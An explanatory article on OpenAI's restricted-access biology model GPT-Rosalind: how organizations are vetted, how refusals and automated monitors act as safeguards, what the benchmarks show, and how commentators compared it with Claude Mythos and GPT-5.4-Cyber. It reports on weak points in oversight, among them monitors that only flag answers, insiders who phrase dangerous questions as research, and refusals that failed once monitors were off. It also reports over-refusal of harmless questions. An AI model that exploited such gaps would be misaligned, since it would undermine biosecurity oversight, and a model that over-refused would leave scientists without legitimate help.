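# GPT-Rosalind and restricted access to AI models for biology

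## What GPT-Rosalind is and why biology research is called dual use

GPT-Rosalind is an AI model for research in biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, the field that turns laboratory findings into treatments. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced it on 16 April 2026 and made it available only to organizations in the United States that had passed a review. OpenAI calls limiting a model to users it has vetted "trusted access". The first customers named in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research institute. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* also lists the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the pharmacy school of the University of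 California, San Francisco.

GPT-Rosalind is named after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. It is a language model, so scientists can ask it questions in words, and it can search the literature, query databases, analyze data and suggest the next experiment. A tool like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has a much narrower use, predicting the shapes of proteins. OpenAI justifies the broader kind of tool by pointing to how long drug development takes. In the United States, a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a biological target to approval, and the company argues that better choices at the start bring benefits at every later stage. Whether higher test scores will shorten that time is still unknown, as the German technology site heise cautioned in *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*.

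The April launch was a research preview, an early, limited release before a product is generally sold. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June. On 11 September, it ended the preview, opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide and announced that it would start charging, but kept the vetting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a further version followed at the end of October.

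### How a specialized model differs from a general one

A specialized model often starts out as a general one, which can answer questions on many subjects, and then gets more training in a single field. OpenAI describes this process most clearly for the June version, in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. The company took GPT-5.5, its flagship general model at the time, and trained it further on life sciences data. The two models perform about the same outside biology. GPT-Rosalind keeps GPT-5.5's skill at writing code and operating software, which OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* presents as one of its main strengths.

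The extra training moderately improves performance within biology. In one of OpenAI's tests, models predict how changes to real laboratory protocols would affect the outcome. The test uses proprietary data that could not have been in the models' training data. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, and generated less text.

OpenAI also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer some advanced biology questions that GPT-5.5 declines, but still to decline malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. This looks like the bigger of the two changes, because more computing time can make up for a lack of specialized training. GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that runs on roughly ten times the computing budget, beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on some of the biology tests in the system card. General models also keep getting better at specialist tasks. In November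 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general GPT-6 models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets.

### The launch results

OpenAI supported the April announcement with two public benchmarks and one private test. BixBench is a set of bioinformatics problems modeled on the data analysis that working biologists do. GPT-Rosalind scored 0.751 on it. The Decoder reports this as a "Pass@1" figure, the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt. OpenAI's general model at the time, GPT-5.4, scored 0.732, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.550. GPT-Rosalind had the highest published score, but it led GPT-5.4, which anyone could already use, by less than two percentage points.

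LABBench2 covers a wider range of research tasks, including finding papers, searching databases, handling genetic sequences and designing protocols. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks, so its specialized training brought no advantage on the other five. OpenAI said the largest gain was on a test of planning DNA cloning work from start to finish.

The private test is the most interesting of the three and the hardest to interpret. OpenAI ran it with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies. In one task the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would function, and in another it had to write new sequences. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the model could not have memorized the answers, which is a common worry with public benchmarks. OpenAI compared the model's results with 57 earlier scores by human experts who work on AI and biology. On prediction,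 the best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile, with no more than two or three human scores higher. On generation, the best of ten ranked around the 84th percentile, with about nine human scores higher.

Taking the best of ten submissions raises the model's expected percentile considerably. If the model were exactly as good as the experts, with each submission a random draw from the same spread of scores, a single submission would average the 50th percentile. The best of ten independent submissions would average about the 91st (ten elevenths of the way up). It would pass the 95th percentile about 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, and the 84th more than 80% of the time. By comparison, the prediction result is a little better than selection alone would give a model of ordinary expert level, and the generation result is a little worse.

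That standard is probably too strict. Ten attempts by one model tend to be more alike than the work of ten different experts, so picking the best one raises the score by less than the calculation assumes. The human scores may also have been people's best attempts and not their only ones, which would make the comparison fairer than it looks, but OpenAI does not say.

Judging the model by the best of ten outputs is close to real use when a laboratory wants a new sequence, because it can make ten candidates, measure them all and keep the best. This is less realistic for predictions, because the laboratory has no answer key with which to pick the best one. The Dyno test is decent evidence that the model can work at the level of a good specialist on an unfamiliar problem, but it does not show that a typical answer from the model beats 95% of experts.

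OpenAI ran or co-ran all these comparisons. Few outsiders could check the results because few had access to the model, and heise noted that OpenAI discloses neither the model's parameters nor detailed analyses of its errors.

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, but as part of the launch it also published a free Life Sciences plugin that anyone could use with Codex, its coding agent. The plugin, available on the code-sharing site GitHub, makes a model like GPT-Rosalind more useful by connecting it to more than 50 public databases and research tools. It also comes with ready-made routines for common jobs, such as looking up a protein's structure or reviewing the literature on a gene. Approved customers could combine the plugin with GPT-Rosalind, and everyone else could run it with OpenAI's ordinary models. In April 2026, these included GPT-5.4, which had scored within two points of GPT-Rosalind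 on BixBench.

### Dual use

Developers hold back a tool for drug discovery because biology research is dual use, meaning its knowledge and tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Many things are dual use to some degree, but biology is a hard case because the harm could be very large and the helpful and harmful uses share so many steps. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that a model that can reason over biological data, predict chemical reactions or guide laboratory work speeds up medicine. The same skills could help a person with little expertise recreate a known biological threat, or help an expert develop a weapon. OpenAI adds that an attacker would still need a laboratory and sensitive materials, and that this barrier is real but not absolute.

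A researcher developing a vaccine needs to understand how a virus infects cells, why some strains spread more easily than others, and how the virus might change to escape existing immunity. Someone who wanted to cause an outbreak would want to know the same things, and the two might type identical questions into a chatbot. The researcher has an employer, a safety committee, a funded project and a different purpose, but the question doesn't show any of these. An attacker can also claim to be a vaccine researcher, and a chatbot with access only to the conversation can't verify the claim.

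Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) argue in *BioTIER* that only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of published biomedical articles is relevant to methods that could lead to a catastrophe. Their group, the biosecurity organization SecureBio, built a benchmark based on that claim. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions and sorted them by how freely an AI model should answer.

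| Tier | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | No general user |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

A product like GPT-Rosalind makes sense because of the questions reserved for verified researchers. These questions cover work that legitimate laboratories do routinely but that has notable potential for misuse, so neither answering them freely for the general public nor refusing outright is fully satisfactory. Marshall and colleagues also concede that there is currently no sharp line between risky and harmless knowledge, only a gradient. Two careful experts could classify the same question differently, and the team required several rounds of review and a consensus before accepting a question.

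### Refusals and automated monitors

Public chatbots cannot check who is asking, so their developers control requests and answers instead. One method is to train the model to refuse certain requests. The other is an automated monitor, software outside the model that flags or blocks unsafe requests or answers. The two can look much alike to a user, who gets no answer in either case. But the developer can tighten or loosen a monitor after release, while changing what the model refuses usually means training it again.

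SecureBio found one such change in 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld answers to 46% of the benchmark's risky questions when the group first tested it and 74% in a July retest. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio reports that all the blocks in the first test were the model's own refusals, while nearly all those in the second came from outside classifiers. Google had apparently added or tightened a monitor without changing the model.

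Developers often use both methods so that one can still work if the other fails. SecureBio tested OpenAI's current flagship model before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused one set of risky requests when OpenAI switched the monitors off. With the full safeguards on, every version consistently refused those requests. After SecureBio reported the early version's failures, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused the requests even without the monitors.

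Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and found that they declined between 5.6% and 96.4% of risky questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined the most. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the general model on sale when GPT-Rosalind appeared, declined 73.3%. GPT-5.5 declined 67.2% in May and 52.3% in July. These figures are based on whether a model gave the substance of what the user asked for. They do not measure whether the answer was correct or would have helped anyone do harm, so a low score is a sign of loose safeguards and only indirectly of danger.

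Models that are strict about risky questions can also block harmless ones, which mostly affects scientists. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest on the risky ones, answered 76.3%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 was more extreme. SecureBio found that it withheld answers to about 99% of the risky questions in the autumn of 2026, and that on 29 October it answered just 37.3% of the harmless ones. A week later it answered 56.7% of the harmless questions while the risky ones stayed blocked, so part of the over-blocking was avoidable. SecureBio believes Anthropic had changed its monitors in between.

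The numbers for harmless questions overstate the trouble for an ordinary biology student, because SecureBio deliberately filled much of that set with topics close to the boundary, where a cautious filter is most likely to make mistakes. But they may be about right for a scientist who studies infectious disease, since she works close to the boundary every day.

### High and Critical capability

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for measuring severe risks, to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. The policy counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, OpenAI tests its models against two thresholds, High capability and the more severe Critical capability.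 An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

For biology, a model reaches High if it can give meaningful help to a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a *known* biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the novice could have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Researchers call this difference uplift, meaning how much a model improves someone's chance of success. Because the 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, a model can rate as High even if a rival's public chatbot already offers the same help.

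The bar for Critical is much higher. A model reaches it if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous *new* threat, comparable to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts in its most serious class. A model also reaches it if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the entire process of producing a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says more simply that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones.

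Before OpenAI releases a High model outside the company, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of misuse, and it must protect the model from theft. If a model reaches Critical, the company commits to halting further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

These definitions date from April 2025 and were still in use at the end of 2026, though perhaps not for much longer. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still includes separate tests for High and Critical biological capability. By then OpenAI had announced one Critical model, Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* makes clear that the designation concerned cybersecurity.

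When OpenAI published the definitions in April 2025, it wrote that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. In July 2025 it treated a model as High in biology for the first time. This was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. By June 2026 OpenAI had also rated GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High in biology, and it placed GPT-Rosalind-5.5 below Critical.

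A High rating therefore does not by itself explain why the public cannot use GPT-Rosalind. GPT-5.5 has the same rating, and OpenAI sells it to anyone, with refusals and automated monitors as safeguards. The framework requires sufficient safeguards, but the company chooses them. OpenAI chose to rely mainly on vetting customers for GPT-Rosalind, which it had trained to answer advanced biology questions.

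## How organizations are vetted and which safeguards apply

A company, institute or laboratory must apply for access to GPT-Rosalind through someone authorized to represent it. Scientists cannot apply on their own, whatever their credentials. If OpenAI approves the application, the organization chooses which of its people may use the model. OpenAI can find out whether the organization exists, what it works on and who is responsible for safety there, which provides some of the context that a public chatbot lacks. OpenAI learns much less about individual users and leaves the organization to vet them.

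### The three principles

Organizations applied for the research preview through OpenAI's web form, *Request access*. The form lists three principles for deciding who gets the model: beneficial use, strong governance and safety oversight, and controlled access.

To meet the beneficial-use test, an organization must do legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit, such as advancing biomedical science, improving public health or strengthening biodefense. Businesses such as Amgen and Moderna can qualify. Reviewers assess the project as well as the organization. According to the June system card, OpenAI requires both a legitimate mission and a credible use for the model.

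Governance and safety oversight covers how an organization supervises its own people. The organization needs clear procedures for reporting misconduct and complying with rules, one named person accountable for safety, and controls against misuse by insiders, meaning anyone who already has legitimate access. Checks on the organization can keep strangers out, but they do little to stop an employee with a valid login who intends to cause harm.

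Controlled access is mostly computer security. The organization may give the model only to people with a defined and approved need for it. Each person should get no more access than the job requires, a rule known as least privilege. The organization also has to withdraw access promptly when the need ends and protect its accounts against hijacking, because an attacker who could not pass the review might otherwise get in with a stolen password.

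OpenAI attaches no measurable standard to any of these principles. Reviewers could disagree about whether a project has a clear public benefit or whether a small company's procedures count as strong governance, and a borderline applicant can't predict whether it will qualify. OpenAI also warned on the form that the release was limited and that organizations it could not admit yet might be eligible later, so a rejection during the preview did not necessarily mean that OpenAI distrusted the applicant.

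### From application to first use

In the preview, the person submitting the form gave contact details and the organization's OpenAI account number, if it had one. They certified that the information was accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. They then went through a short identity check, which required a government ID and basic information about the business.

For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI also runs business verification and compliance screening on every applicant outside government. It doesn't describe the screening further, though compliance screening usually includes a search of sanctions lists. These checks should help keep out shell companies, applicants using false identities, and anyone else OpenAI couldn't reliably identify if something later went wrong. They are much weaker against a dishonest employee at a real company, which helps explain why so many of the conditions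 concern insiders.

Government bodies have a separate route, for approved work on biosecurity, biosafety, public-health preparedness and biodefense.

By November 2026 OpenAI had spelled out the process in more detail. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page for customers, a company or institute goes through these steps:

1. A verified member of the organization signs in and opens the request. This person need not administer the organization's OpenAI account but must have authority to represent it.
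2. The applicant selects the organization and completes its verification.
3. The applicant describes the research and the intended use, and reviews the options for handling data.
4. OpenAI reviews the application and decides what access the organization qualifies for.
5. A verified owner or administrator of the account accepts the terms, acknowledges the price and authorizes activation.
6. The organization gives the model to its approved users.

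Because of the fifth step, a scientist who is allowed to apply cannot commit the organization alone unless she is also one of its administrators.

OpenAI approves use of GPT-Rosalind in a ChatGPT workspace separately from use through its API, which lets a customer's own software call the model. Buying a subscription, joining an approved workspace or installing the Life Sciences plugin does not give a user access to the model. If OpenAI approves one university department, other departments still have to apply.

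In Enterprise workspaces, which OpenAI sells to large organizations, the company tells owners to leave GPT-Rosalind off for ordinary members and turn it on for a special role that they assign to approved users. But a person can hold several roles, and gets access if any one of them allows the model, even if another has it switched off. Owners could therefore give someone access by accident, so OpenAI advises them to review every role a user holds.

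OpenAI sends rejected organizations a decision notice with instructions for asking about the outcome. They can reapply, but a different decision is not guaranteed.

### What customers must do after approval

After approval, customers must keep GPT-Rosalind-5.5 limited to authorized users with a legitimate need, give those users a proper introduction, and maintain the insider controls described in their application. They also need strong login security, role-based permissions, and a process for removing access when people change jobs or finish a project.

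Customers may use the model only for internal work by authorized staff. They may not share login details or offer the model to outsiders through a product, a service or an AI agent. For example, a drug company with API approval can connect GPT-Rosalind to its own research software, but a software company can't sell a drug-design tool that runs on it. Without this rule, one approved customer could give thousands of unvetted people access to the model.

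OpenAI depends on its customers to enforce much of this. It can ask them for information and require them to fix problems, but it mentions no on-site inspections or outside audits in the June system card. A company whose written procedures are better than its practice might therefore keep its access until something visibly went wrong.

### The exchange in GPT-Rosalind-5.5

Customers who accept these conditions get a model that answers more freely. OpenAI set out the terms in the June system card and described trusted access as the "primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The arrangement differs from the one for GPT-5.5 in three main ways.

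| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The general public | Approved organizations |
| Advanced biology questions | Refuses some | Trained not to refuse |
| Malicious requests that would help make a biological weapon | Trained to refuse | Trained to refuse |
| Automated monitors | Can block an answer in real time | Flag activity for later review |

A scientist who studies infectious disease should therefore meet far fewer interruptions than on a public model. An openly malicious request for help with a weapon should still fail, even from an approved customer. But a capable insider can hide his purpose by phrasing a dangerous question as ordinary research, and it will look like the questions that OpenAI trained the model to answer. Protection against that kind of misuse has to come mainly from the vetting and from the employer's supervision of its staff.

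OpenAI still uses automated classifiers to find suspicious activity on GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but they don't block answers in real time as they do on its widely available flagship models. This difference matters most when the model gives a dangerous answer it should have refused, because the user can read and copy the answer before anyone reviews it. OpenAI can then close the account, but it can't take the answer back. On a flagship model, the classifiers might have blocked the answer first.

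The June system card contains no test of how reliably GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses malicious requests. This is a serious gap because refusal is the only safeguard that can stop an answer once a user has access. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that, without monitors, a model's refusals can be weak in one version and reliable in the next. OpenAI published no figures that would let outsiders judge how reliable GPT-Rosalind-5.5's refusals are.

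OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approved the whole plan, vetting and contracts included, and found that it sufficiently mitigated the risk of severe harm.

The extra freedom that organizations get by passing the review applies only to biology. In cybersecurity, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 follows the same model-level rules as GPT-5.5 and still refuses requests that clearly enable harmful activity, such as deploying malicious software or stealing passwords. OpenAI also investigates computer activity that doesn't fit a customer's approved life sciences work.

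It is unclear how much of this already applied to the April model. In the launch announcement, OpenAI described the three principles, heightened security controls and the restriction to approved users, but did not explain which requests the model would refuse or whether monitors could block its answers. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that use during the preview was "subject to abuse guardrails", a phrase that does not identify specific safeguards. OpenAI mentioned no system card in the announcement and no earlier card in the June one, so it may never have published one for the April model. If it didn't, then for the first seven weeks the public had no detailed account of GPT-Rosalind's safeguards.

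### Review and revocation

Because no monitor blocks GPT-Rosalind-5.5's answers as they appear, much depends on OpenAI's review afterwards. OpenAI looks for signs of weapons work, malicious hacking, unauthorized access, and use that differs materially from the purpose it approved. These signs can come from automated classifiers, patterns in an account's or a whole organization's activity, or the customer itself. Specialists, where available, may examine activity that looks high-risk.

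The reviewers compare the customer's activity with its approved use, so knowing the customer helps them interpret its questions. They would expect a series of questions about a dangerous pathogen from a vaccine developer whose application described that project. If the same questions came from a company that had applied to study crop genetics, OpenAI would have reason to ask what had changed. The comparison depends on the description in the application, and a company with a broad research program could describe its purpose so broadly that few questions would look out of place.

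OpenAI may also intervene when there is no sign of misuse. It tries to detect unresolved security problems, lapses in access controls, and material changes in what the customer uses the model for or who uses it. It may respond by increasing monitoring, requesting information, requiring the customer to fix its security or governance, or narrowing or revoking its access. The system card gives no timetable for these steps, so outsiders cannot tell how long a flagged account would stay open.

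The quality of a review also depends on how much OpenAI can see. OpenAI says the process varies with the customer's setup and the information available to it. On its help page, it mentions Zero Data Retention, under which, as the name suggests, OpenAI keeps no copy of the customer's data. GPT-Rosalind approval does not automatically activate this arrangement. Drug companies have good commercial reasons to want it for unpublished research. If OpenAI agreed to it for a GPT-Rosalind customer, its reviewers would have fewer records to examine after a warning.

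### How access widened between April and October

At the launch on 16 April, only qualified Enterprise customers in the United States could apply. OpenAI had written that it would begin there, so it presumably already planned to expand access. IT Brief New Zealand reported that preview use did not count against a customer's existing credits.

OpenAI's first expansion of access was for biodefense. On 29 May, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it invited companies, academic teams and nonprofits anywhere in the world that develop defenses against biological threats to apply, and offered to sponsor their access. The same day, it extended access to selected US government and allied partners with approved public health and biodefense missions. Early participants included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center, and the Coalition for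 Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organization that funds vaccine development.

On 3 June, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and opened the preview to eligible organizations worldwide. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) describes this as the first worldwide opening, which is true for ordinary customers, but biodefense developers abroad had already been able to apply for five days. OpenAI also began offering a workspace that it manages to qualified organizations without an Enterprise account. For a small biotechnology company in the United States, the workspace probably mattered more than the worldwide opening.

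OpenAI ended the preview on 11 September and put the model on general sale, still subject to vetting. Its notice that day again described the model as available globally, which had been the policy since June. Published prices took effect on 5 October.

On 15 October, OpenAI introduced the Rosalind Academic Plan in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The plan gives eligible university laboratories in the United States sponsored access to the model. The head of the laboratory, or a designated lead, applies on its behalf and then controls who in the group can use the model. The plan is for laboratories at universities without an OpenAI Enterprise agreement. Laboratories at universities with an agreement go through that instead.

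The Academic Plan is more limited than an Enterprise contract. It includes free seats but no API access, so a laboratory cannot build the model into its own automated software. OpenAI's enterprise privacy and security arrangements do not automatically apply either, so a group that works with patient records would have to check the plan's data rules before uploading anything.

### The Research and Discovery tiers

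In October, a second version of GPT-Rosalind, called "Discovery", appeared on OpenAI's price list beside the existing "Research" model, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026). The two were listed without an explanation of how they differed, and both cost $5 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $25 per million output tokens. The article's headline suggested that Discovery might be a new model for making drugs.

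OpenAI's help page instead describes the Discovery tier as the existing 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than the Research tier. OpenAI intends Discovery for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analyzing data, writing scientific code, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for what the company calls frontier biological work, and includes GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI uses an organization's application to decide which tier it qualifies for. Discovery customers that want to move up to Research have to go through another review.

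The tiers make the June arrangement less all-or-nothing, because OpenAI can now admit an organization to GPT-Rosalind while monitoring it more closely and withholding the newest model. A customer that mainly needs help with data analysis may lose little, and it pays the same price per token as a Research customer using the 5.5 model. The help page does not specify whether Discovery's stricter monitoring can block an answer or only flag it. If it can block answers, Discovery customers are closer to the position of GPT-5.5's public users than the name GPT-Rosalind suggests.

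OpenAI published the system card addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, which customers see as GPT-6 Rosalind Research, on 30 October. Its safeguards section begins with trust-based access, as in June, and then covers OpenAI's measures for model behavior and the surrounding system. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without real-time blocking in June, but that does not mean GPT-Rosalind-6 also lacks it.

Access to the new model is also narrower. OpenAI offers it to a limited set of organizations in the Research tier, which can use it in Codex and in a tool called Work but not in ordinary chat. Their existing approval does not turn it on automatically. In Enterprise workspaces, it is off by default during a two-week preview, when administrators can enable it for approved Research users and decide who should have it afterwards. API customers need approval for this specific model, even if they were approved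 for an earlier one.

### Three applicants

Suppose that three groups want GPT-Rosalind for ordinary research on inherited diseases: a US drug company that already has an OpenAI Enterprise contract, a laboratory at a US university, and a laboratory at a university in another country. Each tries to get access in April, in June after the worldwide opening, and in November. All three can meet OpenAI's standards for research, governance and security, so each group's access depends only on whether there is a way for it to get access at the time.

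| Applicant | April | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug company | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply for Research or Discovery |
| US university laboratory | Only through a university with an Enterprise contract | Through its university, even without an Enterprise contract | Through its university's Enterprise agreement or, if there is none, the Academic Plan |
| University laboratory abroad | Cannot apply | Through its university | Through its university, but not under the Academic Plan |

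The drug company could apply in April, June or November, but its access would differ each time. In April it could use the original model without consuming its credits. In June it would get GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which would refuse fewer of its requests because the company had been vetted. By November it would have to pay, and OpenAI would decide its tier. With Research approval, it might also get GPT-6 Rosalind Research if OpenAI included the company in the limited group.

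In April, the US university laboratory can get access only if its university has an Enterprise contract, whatever the quality of the laboratory's work. Some academic institutions do have access at this stage, and The Decoder listed the pharmacy school of the University of California, San Francisco, among the early users. In June, the university can apply for a workspace managed by OpenAI, but this still requires somebody with authority to represent the institution, and a busy university office may be slow to do this for one research group. In November, the Academic Plan removes that obstacle by letting the head of the laboratory apply directly.

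From June, the foreign laboratory's university can apply, and would have to pass the same review as a university in the United States. If the laboratory worked on pandemic preparedness instead of inherited disease, it could also have applied through Rosalind Biodefense from 29 May and asked OpenAI to sponsor its access. By November the laboratory is at a disadvantage again, because the free seats go only to laboratories in the United States. Its university needs an Enterprise or Business agreement and has to pay for what the laboratory uses.

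That laboratory does have a cheaper option. In November, OpenAI announced in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that it would expand a separate program to give up to 200,000 researchers worldwide free access to ChatGPT. It planned to award 50,000 new grants, first-come, first-served, from 23 November, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators. The laboratory could also use the free Life Sciences plugin with OpenAI's general models. It would then have current models and the same public databases, but those models would be more likely than GPT-Rosalind to refuse advanced biology questions.

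## How commentators compared it with Claude Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber

GPT-Rosalind was the third AI model in ten days that a leading developer kept from the general public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organizations. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted computer-security specialists, on 14 April, and GPT-Rosalind two days later. The companies restricted access for different reasons, and GPT-Rosalind has more in common with GPT-5.4-Cyber than with Mythos, although journalists soon described the three launches as a single trend.

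### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general model that Anthropic held back because it was unusually good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), only the most skilled people could still match it at finding software flaws that let an attacker crash a computer or break into it, and at writing code to exploit them. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

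In one test with flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote two in several hundred attempts, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Mythos Preview also improved at tasks unrelated to security, scoring 97.6% on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad, up from 42.3%. Anthropic attributes the hacking ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so the company apparently could not have made a safer version by leaving out specialist training.

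Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability before long, including some who might not care about safety. It set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could find and fix flaws first. Eleven outside partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Only maintainers of open-source software could apply for access.

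Partners could use the model for defensive security work and agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times what OpenAI later charged for GPT-Rosalind.

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public. On the day the restriction began, it said it wanted to release models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

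### GPT-5.4-Cyber and Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI adapted GPT-5.4-Cyber from GPT-5.4, which was already available to the public. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes extra training for security work and a lower "refusal boundary", which means the model declines fewer legitimate requests. Its new abilities include examining a compiled program for malicious code without the source code.

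OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.4 High in cybersecurity and considered its safeguards good enough for broad release. It deliberately loosened those safeguards for GPT-5.4-Cyber, replacing some of the model's refusals with checks on customers. OpenAI argued that models trained to be more permissive about security work need tighter limits on who can use them.

OpenAI ran these checks through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, started in February. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) explains that individuals could verify their identity on a website, while company teams applied through an OpenAI account representative. Approved users got versions of OpenAI's existing models that interrupted security work less often. Users willing to go through further checks could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

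OpenAI planned to expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a smaller group of vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. It also gave the model to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate. Under Glasswing, Anthropic instead admitted about 50 organizations responsible for important software.

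In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the software developer and blogger Simon Willison called GPT-5.4-Cyber OpenAI's apparent answer to Mythos and found the announcement hard to follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, described the launch in *AI #164* as similar to that of Mythos but with a less capable model. OpenAI's announcement came a week after Anthropic's, which suggests competition. But OpenAI had started its access program two months before Anthropic's Glasswing, so it did not copy the basic idea.

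OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind two days later, saying it wanted to reach the scientists and organizations best placed to improve human health while keeping strong safeguards against biological misuse.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4-Cyber | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April | 14 April | 16 April |
| Type of model | New general model | Version of GPT-5.4 for security work | Specialized model for life sciences |
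| Stated reason for the limit | Hacking ability that needed new safeguards | Fewer refusals than the public model | Protection against biological misuse |
| First users | About 50 organizations | Vetted security companies, organizations and researchers | Approved US Enterprise customers |
| Who could apply | Open-source maintainers | Individuals and teams | Organizations |

### The argument that the launches were one trend

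In a TIME article on 24 April, Nikita Ostrovsky grouped the three models together as part of a new and worrying trend of AI companies judging their most capable models too powerful for the general public. The news site Jaano Junction republished the article as *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told TIME that developers were restricting these models because some of the capabilities worried them.

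This describes Mythos well, but it fits the two OpenAI models less well, and the article itself contains some evidence against it. Ostrovsky found it unclear why OpenAI had restricted GPT-Rosalind in particular. An OpenAI spokesperson said that relying on trusted partners let the company offer more capable systems to verified users sooner, while still managing the risk. That is a reason to give some people early access, but it does not commit OpenAI to the view that the model was too dangerous for everyone else.

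Ostrovsky also pointed out that AI companies had previously restricted sensitive biology and security questions for everybody. The new models relaxed some of those limits for trusted users. On this view, GPT-5.4-Cyber helped security specialists without taking anything from the public, because GPT-5.4 stayed on sale with its existing safeguards. With Mythos, however, the public went without a much stronger model for every purpose, including harmless ones like writing ordinary software.

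TIME's article might also have given readers too high an opinion of GPT-Rosalind. It describes the model as significantly better than OpenAI's public models at chemistry, biology and experimental design, but GPT-Rosalind only narrowly beat GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's own benchmarks. It may have been OpenAI's best model for biology, though the launch results didn't show it to be as far ahead of the public models as Mythos was in hacking.

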